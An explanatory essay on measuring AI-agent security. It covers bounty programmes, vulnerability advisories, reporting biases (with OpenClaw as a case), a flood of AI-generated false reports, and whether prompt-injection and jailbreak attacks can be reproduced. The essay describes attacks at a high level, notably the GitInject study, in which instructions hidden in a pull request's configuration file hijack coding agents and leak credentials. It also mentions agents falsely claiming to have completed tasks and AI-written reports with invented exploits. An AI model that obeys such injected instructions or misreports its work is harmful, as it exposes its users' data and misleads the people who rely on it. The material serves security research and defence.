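A company can also change its mind about whether a report describes a model's behaviour or a security flaw. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bounty. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a separate bounty for jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $25,000. According to Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a somewhat sensational blog post, Anthropic first closed one of Rehberger's reports as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope, then accepted the same flaw as a valid security issue after public discussion. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (January 2026) covered the spread of the problem to Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic built on the same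 foundations as Claude Code.

Changes in bounty rules also make trends hard to interpret. Microsoft raised its Copilot awards in November 2024, began paying for moderate flaws in February 2025, and dropped its "model manipulation" category that September. Any change in the number of paid Copilot reports over those months would partly reflect these policy changes.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic has confirmed the flaw in writing. OpenAI keeps a CVE identifier reserved until disclosure, then lists it on a public page with a link to an advisory, which is better than what Guan got from any of his three vendors.

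### What the advisories record

Advisories are easier to study than bounty reports because anyone can download them. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from GitHub's public database, dated January 2025 to January 2026, that mentioned something related to language models. They examined each advisory's weakness class, a label from a standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration.

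The labels were mostly familiar. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation turns stored data back into live program objects, which is dangerous if an attacker supplied the data. The researchers found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to language models. When they collected the data, about a fifth of the flaws had no fix.

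Counting labels is a weak test of novelty because advisory writers must choose from a catalogue developed for ordinary software. Shifat and colleagues found a more serious gap in the advisories themselves, which have no field for the model's part in a flaw. The label for a flaw in the spacy-llm package, for example, correctly recorded code injection but didn't record that the attack went through the package's prompt templates. Someone searching by label would find this flaw among hundreds of bugs that have nothing to do with AI.

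The researchers drew a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled each by hand, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Two people labelled every advisory separately and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), then settled their differences. They assigned 44 advisories to supply chain risk, 20 to "excessive agency", meaning that the model had more power to act than was safe, and 18 to prompt injection. Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Ten of the 18 prompt injections also involved excessive agency, which fits the pattern in Rehberger's posts.

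A high share for supply chain risk was likely from the start, because that category covers flaws in the third-party components developers use to build their products, and GitHub's database consists largely of such flaws.

#### What the keyword filter could miss

Shifat and colleagues found their 295 advisories by searching for words such as "llm", "gpt", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp" (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools). When they checked the affected packages, they found that 35 of the advisories, or 12%, concerned software unrelated to language models. They could not measure how many relevant advisories the search missed.

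Nobody knows how many relevant advisories the search missed. A maintainer who finds that a coding assistant passes unchecked text to the command line might write a two-sentence advisory about command injection and never mention a model. If the package had an unfamiliar name, the filter would miss it. These omissions wouldn't be random, because advisories written as conventional bug reports are the most likely to leave out the model. The true share of conventional flaws could therefore be higher than the study suggests. But the writer of an advisory may also leave out the model because they overlooked its role, and then the missing cases would include attacks that depend on it.

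The study also left out vendors' own advisories and separate CVE records, such as Microsoft's record for EchoLeak. Products that run on a vendor's servers are generally more likely to appear in those sources than in a database of open-source packages.

#### How often the model matters

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) avoided the keyword problem by starting from a list of products. They took all 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, and matched their names against the affected-product fields in three public databases. Removing duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers then worked out whether an attacker would need the model to exploit each one.

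They counted only 41, or 1.4%. In 20 of those, the model generated code or an expression that the software then executed. Seven involved database queries that the model wrote, and another seven involved an agent's choice or use of tools.

This 1.4% and the 18% for prompt injection in the GitHub sample come from differently selected records, so the gap between them is not evidence that either team made a mistake. Ma and colleagues started with every recorded flaw in their components, including flaws in file handling and web pages, and excluded cases with insufficient evidence. Shifat and colleagues sampled advisories that already mentioned language models and came from packages with some connection to them. Both results suggest that much of the public record on AI software concerns ordinary bugs, so readers can learn very little about prompt injection from a headline total of "AI vulnerabilities".

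Just over half of the 41 flaws were rated critical, a much larger share than among conventional vulnerabilities. This may be because model output that reaches a command line is very dangerous. Selection could also contribute, since people are less likely to seek a CVE for an agent that only gave a silly answer, and the CVE rules would exclude such a case anyway.

### The flood of AI-written reports

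All of these records depend on somebody having time to check what comes in, which became difficult in 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data transfer tool curl, suspended its paid bounty in January after an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

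A false report takes seconds to generate but can take an engineer hours to disprove. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that some of the reports Google was receiving by March contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for certain flaws in less important projects.

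From 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers code it gives away, such as the programming language Go. Google said it did so because automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" of them were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google published no figures for either claim. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

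The pause is weaker evidence about agents than it might seem. Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws closely linked to its AI products to the separate AI programme, even when the code is open source. Someone who hijacked a Google agent on 2 October could therefore still report it. The company also kept accepting reports about the open-source supply chain.

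A chatbot can write a plausible report about an agent as easily as one about a programming language, so agent programmes can be flooded too. Anthropic's rules already allow it to close theoretical or false reports written by AI, and require a working demonstration. Agent reports are in some ways harder to check. An attack that works half the time may fail on a reviewer's first try, and a reviewer with 200 more reports waiting may not try again. But a made-up attack on a hosted agent should be easier to dismiss if, as at Microsoft, the researcher has to identify the conversation in which it supposedly took place. None of these companies publishes how many agent reports it receives and rejects, so it is unknown whether the flood has slowed or distorted any agent programme.

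### AI also finds real flaws

Some AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities. Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in another user's browser, in the company's own web applications. PageBreak's operators can test a suspected flaw before reporting it, whereas an outside bounty hunter can leave the testing to the company. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence across the field in *SoK* and concluded that by October 2025 AI agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

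Bounty payments are consistent with a real increase in useful findings, but they can't show how much of it came from AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record $20 million in the latest year, compared with 344 researchers and $17 million the year before. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. A month after Google's pause, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security reward ranges more than fourfold on average. Microsoft and OpenAI were evidently still willing to pay for outside reports.

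Even a surge in valid reports would make the record harder to use for estimating risk. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in all kinds of software more than doubled in 2026, and that severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more turned up several times more often than before. If advisories about agents doubled over the same period, much of the increase could likewise have occurred because bugs had become easier to find, and the agents might be no more vulnerable than they were a year earlier.

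## How selection shapes what gets reported

Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories that GitHub published in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, had the most, with 629. This may only be because more people were examining OpenClaw than other software, not because it is unusually dangerous.

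The same data contain an isolated spike in 2022 because GitHub imported a backlog of old records from NVD, not because software had become less safe that month.

### Four kinds of bias

People who maintain vulnerability databases have complained for years about how others use their numbers. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four biases that distort vulnerability counts. Steve Christey worked on MITRE's CVE list and Brian Martin on OSVDB, another large database. OpenClaw's short history provides an example of each bias.

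Selection bias arises from which systems people choose to study and how they search them for faults. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that this made it a very visible target before it had a mature process for handling reports. They count 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. An agent with the same faults but only 200 users might have had no advisories.

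Publication bias concerns how much of their work researchers publish, from nothing to full technical detail. Failed attacks on OpenClaw, for example, produce no advisories. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, warns that the academic literature may overstate how well defences work, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Readers who compare blog posts with papers may therefore be comparing successful attacks with successful defences.

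Christey and Martin use the term "abstraction bias" for differences in what counts as one vulnerability. One database might give ten related flaws a single identifier, while another gives them ten. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each one checks separately whether a sender has permission to use the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues found 119 advisories in this part of the software and traced them to one recurring cause, the checks' reliance on sender details that could change. A database could count these as 119 flaws or as one design mistake made many times.

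The number of vulnerabilities reported for a product also depends on whether analysts count advisories or CVEs, and the two counts could differ tenfold. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* reports that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, and that the security company VulnCheck sought to handle CVE identifiers for 170 that had none. *ASTELD* (2026) found that public trackers listed over 100 advisories but only ten or so CVEs, while vendors' summaries gave larger totals under other counting rules.

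What counts as one flaw is even less clear with prompt injection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post, argues that researchers should disclose weaknesses in an agent's architecture instead of each prompt that works, since another working prompt is often found the same day a vendor blocks the last one. Under that rule, a hundred working prompts might count as one flaw.

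Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking, scoring and cataloguing a flaw. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote on the project's blog that it had received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of these, in effect, listed as a flaw the agent's ability to run commands, which it was designed to do.

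Steinberger's team decided which reports were invalid, and it had an interest in the answer. But outside researchers also rejected many claims in a different set of reports. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 358 public issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository and kept only 180 as concrete security reports. Christey and Martin describe a related problem with severity scores. Analysts often score a vague report for the worst possible impact, so the reports with the least information can look the most alarming.

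### One researcher and a spike

Christey and Martin's most striking case is from August 2008, when one researcher using a crude but effective method caused a large spike in reports of symlink flaws. A symlink is a file that points to another file. If a program writes to a temporary file with a predictable name, another user of the same computer may be able to create a symlink with that name first, causing the program to overwrite the file the symlink points to.

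Christey and Martin don't name the researcher, but the date and method match a thread on a mailing list for developers of Debian, a free operating system. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 22 CVE entries connected with that thread, 21 of which were published on either 18 November or 8 December 2008. A chart of CVE entries would therefore show a surge in symlink flaws at the end of the year, three months after somebody searched a large collection of packages for them.

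Some of the findings were also doubtful. In a reply to the thread, Fernández-Sanguino Peña (2008) pointed out that simple search tools produce false positives, because they flag scripts that try a safe method first and use the risky one only as a fallback. The vendor disputes the flaw in at least one of the 22 entries.

A chart of agent flaws would probably have a similar bump in August 2025, when Johann Rehberger ran the Month of AI Bugs.

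### How the safer product can have more reports

A simple formula shows how far report counts can mislead:

expected reports = number of flaws × chance that someone finds each flaw × chance that the finder publishes it

Suppose product A is a popular open-source agent, and product B is an agent that a few banks use under contract. The numbers are invented.

| Product | Flaws | Chance found | Chance published | Expected reports |
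|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, once popular | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24 |

Product B has three times as many flaws as A but fewer than half as many reports. If the flaws are equally serious, A is safer but has the worse public record. If B then becomes as popular and as open as A, its expected reports rise from 3 to 24 even if its code doesn't change. A journalist could reasonably, but wrongly, write that B's security had collapsed.

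Reports also lead to repairs. If both vendors fix every published flaw and nothing else, A will have 12 flaws left and B will have 57, so the product with more reports will have improved more.

To estimate the number of flaws from the number of reports, an analyst needs to know what share of flaws become public. In the example, that share is 40% for A and 5% for B. Nobody has comparable figures for real agents, so ranking products by number of reports is close to meaningless.

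### What draws attention to an agent

Popular agents are usually easy to access. Anyone can install OpenClaw and read its code, and an attack on an agent may need nothing more technical than an email in plain English. A manufacturer's internal purchasing agent is much harder for an outsider to test. Public reports are therefore likely to cover coding tools and personal assistants more than agents inside companies, even where those could do more damage.

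Researchers also benefit from a striking result. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw a "career trophy", and his main example of the problem is *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that they gave the agents broad access to the machine, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits damage), and that the headlines left this out. He says the paper later added an acknowledgment about the guardrails. The results are relevant to customers who run OpenClaw that carelessly, as some surely do, but they don't show what happens to people who leave the protections on.

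Collections of incidents are similarly skewed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, notes that the AI Incident Database favours visible or newsworthy cases because it relies on media reports and public submissions.

Other reports come from companies with something to sell. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Stanislav Fort, the security company's co-founder and chief scientist, announces that AISLE's AI system had found 15 of the 73 OpenClaw flaws disclosed by that point, or 21%. The post includes a leaderboard with AISLE at the top. Fort acknowledges that AISLE usually works on software such as OpenSSL, which experts have been hardening for decades, while OpenClaw was a few months old and, in his view, few people had audited it. A company that wants a long list of findings quickly will do better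 with a new, famous agent than with OpenSSL.

None of this makes AISLE's findings false. OpenClaw published advisories for all 15, and Fort says they are patched. The incentive mainly affects which products get audited and how much publicity the results receive. It can also produce useful detail, such as Fort's leaderboard of who reported what. Suwansathit and colleagues describe OpenClaw's first 73 advisories as a "coordinated" audit, but the leaderboard, which apparently covers the same 73, credits AISLE, five other named sources and a larger group of occasional contributors with 31 credits between them. That looks more like many people reporting separately at around the same time.

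### Flaws that stay hidden

Secrecy clauses and unannounced fixes keep some real flaws out of public reports, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* adds that an attack may go unreported because nobody has detected the attacker. Readers therefore cannot correct for selection just by assuming that the reports exaggerate the problem.

Fear of legal trouble also discourages research. According to Lawfare, anti-hacking laws in the United States and Britain often fail to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes researchers without elite connections who worry about breaking a company's terms of service, losing their accounts or hurting their chances of a job there. Some have lost accounts. Companies give certain researchers explicit permission,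 but this lets the companies choose who examines them.

SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a framework from the bug bounty company HackerOne that lets organisations authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer testers legal protection. The framework can help only where an organisation adopts it. None of the ten US state bills on frontier AI covered by *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

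Other flaws stay private because they are worth money. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then stopped disclosing the details because they gave his new business a competitive advantage. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists a court-confirmed sale of eight exploits to a broker, Operation Zero, for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. Nothing indicates that these exploits involved agents, but a researcher less scrupulous than Aonan Guan might have looked for a buyer willing to pay more than the $100 Anthropic offered.

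These pressures distort different quantities, so they don't cancel out. A reader of the public record could easily overestimate how often an attack works on a given agent, because failed attempts go unpublished, and underestimate how many ways there are to attack it, because some flaws go unpublished too.

### Instructions change the results

After choosing a product, a researcher still selects what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. These included the kind of harm to look for, whether the text defined harm or gave examples, and length, which ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

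They then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, the same model wrote 100 attack prompts and refined them using the target's replies. Running these against five target models produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

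The average success rates differed noticeably:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The last row combines results that varied considerably by kind of harm. More specific instructions lowered the success rate of attacks aimed at physical harm and harm to autonomy, and the rebound at the specific end of the scale came entirely from psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm in general worked 13.9% of the time, but naming a particular kind of physical harm lowered this to about 5%, apparently because it triggered refusals. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds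 of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

Feffer and colleagues experimentally varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so those comparisons rest on five documents that differed in many other ways. The result for definitions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The study used one judge and mainly one attacker, though the main patterns held with a leading proprietary model as the attacker and then as a target.

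The biggest limitation is that models played the attackers. A person may ignore the instructions, ask what they mean or follow a hunch, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. The attacks also tried to elicit harmful text, so the percentages don't apply to hijacking an agent that has access to someone's mailbox. Selection also affected which models they tested, because they asked several companies for permission to test closed models, got no reply and left those models out.

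The study still gives a good reason to distrust a success rate published without the testers' instructions. Two teams testing the same model could get quite different rates because only one team's instructions included examples. Bounty hunters also work from instructions, since a programme's scope defines which findings earn a payment, and independent researchers set their own, perhaps without noticing.

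### Why existence claims survive

Defenders of informal reports can accept nearly all of this and still argue that selection undermines claims about how often a failure happens, but not claims that it can happen. The most severe flaw AISLE found let an anonymous caller get past OpenClaw's list of approved callers, and AISLE's wish for publicity doesn't change whether that was possible. Attackers can also choose a popular product, try many prompts and keep the one that works, so an unrepresentative demonstration may be what people securing an agent need to see.

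That reply is right about selection, publication and abstraction. It works less well for measurement bias, which can produce reports of flaws that don't exist. When maintainers reject 95 of 109 critical reports, an unchecked report of a critical flaw is poor evidence that the flaw exists. Readers have reason to want a reproducible demonstration or the vendor's confirmation before believing it. Evidence of flaws in OpenClaw also doesn't show that a rival agent with no reports is safe, because people may not have tested the rival.

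### Better records of effort

Researchers could make their reports much more informative by recording the hours they spent, the products they tried, the instructions they worked from and the number of attempts they made, including failed ones. Ten flaws found in an afternoon suggest a much riskier product than ten found in a year.

Null results would help too. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes giving an OpenClaw agent an email address and inviting the public to extract a secret from it. The agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, and the secret never leaked. If the emails had been independent attempts under constant conditions, the true success rate would be below about 0.08% with 95% confidence.

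By Fernando Irarrázaval's own account, the attacks on his agent weren't independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks the agent started skipping emails, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. An ordinary user's agent would have no such warning. Irarrázaval also used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and he thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than the mostly one-shot attempts he saw. Even so, he published the number of attempts, the agent's configuration and a log of the attacks, which is more than most reports of successful attacks include.

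Vendors could help others estimate how many flaws an agent has by publishing counts of duplicate reports. Suppose one tester finds 10 flaws and another, working separately, finds 12, and 4 appear on both lists. The second tester has found 40% of the first tester's flaws. If they have also found 40% of all the agent's flaws, the total is about 30. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. The estimate will be too low if both testers find mainly the easy flaws, but it is better than counting reports. Bounty programmes already have the data because they have to identify duplicates to refuse payment for them.

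Organisers can also name the targets before anyone starts, which keeps products that nobody breaks on the record. Trend Micro reports that the target list for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Readers would still need to know how many teams tried to break each product, since one may go unbroken because no team tried.

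## Whether reported attacks can be reproduced

The simplest way to check a report is to have someone else repeat the attack. For an ordinary software bug, this usually shows whether the report is right, because an engineer can install the same version, enter the same input and see whether the program crashes. But a second tester can follow every step of an honest report about an agent and see nothing go wrong.

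### Why a second tester may see nothing

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so an agent can behave differently every time it runs. *The Great Pretender*, a paper on jailbreaks by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), reports that some models still varied with this randomness turned off. Results vary widely even without an attack. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave four models eight tries at each of 25 tasks. Each model had between 11 and 19 tasks that it completed on some tries and failed on others. An injected instruction is another task for the agent, so there is little reason to expect attacks to produce steadier results.

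Hosted models also change, sometimes under the same name. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tried 1,000 times to extract a secret key from each of several dated versions of OpenAI's models. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Those models are now obsolete, but readers of a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" couldn't have known which rate to expect. Of 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, 53 didn't identify the model precisely enough for others to reproduce the work, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

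Whether an attack can be reproduced can depend on how the agent is configured. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes how the security company Noma got an agent to post a file from a private project as a public comment. A tester who repeated everything else would still get nothing if their agent had no access to the private project.

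Two testers may also disagree about whether the same output counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks written in languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when software searched the replies for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them against scoring instructions. A model judge's verdict on the same reply can also vary from run to run. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the drop disappeared once they set the judge to give consistent verdicts. Agent attacks are often easier to score, since a log can show whether the agent sent an email.

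The last obstacle is that authors often withhold the exact text of an attack to keep criminals from copying it, which also prevents honest testers from reproducing it.

### What five failures show

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An engineer who tries the attack five times will therefore report "could not reproduce" more often than not, even though the flaw is real.

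| True success rate | Chance that five tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five failed attempts to reproduce an attack are good evidence against a 50% success rate but poor evidence against a 10% success rate.

A single success is equally weak evidence of the rate. If a researcher tried an attack once and it worked, the true rate could be as low as about 5%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At any lower rate, a single try would succeed less than one time in twenty. If she made 20 tries and reported only that the attack had worked, the bound falls to about 0.26%. A reader who doesn't know about the failures will overestimate how easily a second tester should find the flaw.

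In practice, repeated tries aren't always independent. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported the results of repeating five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times each against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each try, practically all would have worked at least once. More likely, some worked nearly always and others almost never, and repetition helped only with those in between. Someone who sees an attack fail five times may be facing one that works 10% of the time, or one that can't work at all in her configuration, and repeating it is a slow way to find out which.

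### What a 50% threshold leaves out

OpenAI's rule that an agent hijacking must work at least half the time is sensible for triage, because an engineer who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once.

If a reviewer requires at least five successes in ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 10% will pass only about once in 600 reviews. But an attacker who can send the same agent 20 emails has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the product. A mail agent reads whatever arrives, and a failed injection may look like ordinary spam, so the attacker may get many tries. An agent that alerts somebody after the first suspicious message is much harder to attack, even if each try is equally likely to succeed.

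With only ten tries, a review can also misclassify an attack whose true success rate is near the threshold. An attack that works 50% of the time would fall below the threshold in 38% of reviews, and one that works 40% of the time would meet it in 37%.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose an even stricter standard, counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works in every one of a set number of repeats, because they consider a reliable attack more dangerous than a lucky one. That is a reasonable way to compare attack methods, but a company with an exposed agent has more use for the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. A bounty programme could serve both purposes by asking for the number of attempts and the number of successes, then judging them against how many attempts a real attacker would plausibly get.

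### GitInject: attacks on live GitHub automation

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to make agent attacks repeatable on a live platform. The researchers studied coding agents that start automatically when a stranger files an issue or opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the coding-tool maker Cline.

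For each run, the GitInject software creates a new project on GitHub and installs a workflow, the file that sets when GitHub starts the agent and what the agent may do. It then submits the malicious contribution, lets the agent run, inspects the result and deletes the project. GitHub's records show most outcomes, such as whether a credential appeared in a public comment. Some attacks try to make an AI reviewer overlook a security flaw. Success leaves no such record, so a language model judged these attacks, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

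Most of the eleven named attacks in the paper are the researchers' own, so the paper does not simply repeat earlier disclosures, although two of the attacks belong to a class that others had already made public. The team tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the team rated high severity.

#### The same instruction through two channels

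The results depended heavily on where the attacker put the instruction. Six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every injected command in the text of an issue or pull request, but seven of the nine followed similar commands in a configuration file, where a project's owners give the agent standing instructions. The attacker included such a file in the proposed change, and the harness loaded it as though the owners had written it.

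Among the newest models tested from each company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration-file attacks, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. All three companies have since released newer models, which could behave differently.

Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and on GitHub the five runs either all succeeded or all failed. They calculate that no successes in five runs is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and five successes with a rate as low as 57%. They also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each. All 20 reworded versions succeeded through the configuration file and failed through the pull request text. In this check, which used only one model and one workflow, the channel mattered far more than the wording.

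#### Platforms, accounts and simulators

When the researchers moved two of the attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, the configuration-file versions worked in all five runs on both platforms. An attempt to steal a credential through the pull request text failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. A tester with access only to GitLab would have correctly reported that the attack could not be reproduced there.

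The team discarded one attack that used error logs to make an agent replace a published release with unreviewed code. It worked five times out of five from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account the agent never started, because GitHub leaves out information the workflow needs when a contribution comes from outside. A report that doesn't specify whose account sent the malicious text can therefore describe a reproducible attack and still greatly overstate the danger.

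Simulators were poor at predicting which attacks would work on live GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues compared 69 test cases on the live site with the same cases in three existing simulators. Fourteen attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo correctly predicted four of them and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none of the 14. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators were never meant to imitate GitHub, but a failed rerun in a simulator is still weak grounds for dismissing a report about a live product.

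GitInject is less informative about how many projects are exposed. It covers only agents that run without a maintainer's approval, and GitHub can require that approval for outside contributors. For Google's agent, the team also switched to a trigger that Google documents with a security warning, because the default would have withheld some secrets. A search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, but that count doesn't show how many of those projects let a stranger start it.

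### Reruns of other people's attacks

Published attacks on AI agents are rarely rerun independently. In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a group of GitHub workflow flaws it called PromptPwnd and wrote that it had reproduced the attack in a private test environment. This is stronger evidence than a theoretical warning, but Aikido was repeating its own attack, and outsiders could not observe the test.

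GitInject provides a partial check on Aikido's report. One of its attacks in the class that Aikido described got Cline's agent, running the older GPT-4o mini model, to list its owner's private projects in all five runs. Similar attacks on Anthropic's and Google's workflows failed with every model tested. So the weakness was real, but it didn't appear in every product of the same kind.

The comparison with Aonan Guan's disclosure is harder to interpret. Guan put his instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. Isbarov and colleagues tried four comparable attacks on Anthropic's agent, and all four failed. But they didn't use Guan's prompts, and Anthropic had already received his report, so the failures don't count against his account. GitHub's failure to reproduce Guan's finding was also weak evidence against it, since GitHub later paid him.

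Researchers have done much more work on reproducing chatbot jailbreaks than attacks on agents. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into working code for 30 attacks. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The procedure also favoured high results, because an attack got an extra round of repairs only if it fell more than ten points short of the published figure.

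*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), by contrast, reports failing to reproduce some published success rates and notes that studies define success differently. In one study, an attack succeeds only if the model fulfils a harmful request, while in another it succeeds if the model doesn't refuse. Together, the two projects suggest that most published jailbreaks are real but that their exact success rates are not very reliable. Agent attacks have more parts that can differ, including tools, permissions and accounts, so their reported success rates are probably no more reliable.

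### Then, now and after a fix

People who dispute whether an attack is reproducible often confuse three questions: whether it worked when the researcher reported it, whether it works now, and whether the same weakness can still be exploited in another way after a fix.

A failed rerun today shows very little about whether an attack worked last year, because the system may have changed since. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun EchoLeak against the Copilot of early 2025, because Microsoft has changed the product on its own servers. The evidence for that flaw is Aim's account and Microsoft's acknowledgment, which together are enough. A tester can reinstall an old version of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, but the hosted model it used may no longer be available.

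Rerunning a reported attack shows whether it works now, which is mostly what customers want to know. But an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to a repair. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) sorts the failures of attacks that try to make an agent misuse a resource available to it. With both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 51% of failures occurred because the agent refused, asked for confirmation or otherwise reacted to a safety concern. In the rest, the agent never used the resource, tried and failed, or claimed to have finished without evidence that it had. If an attack fails only because the agent can't carry it out, it could succeed after the vendor upgrades the model.

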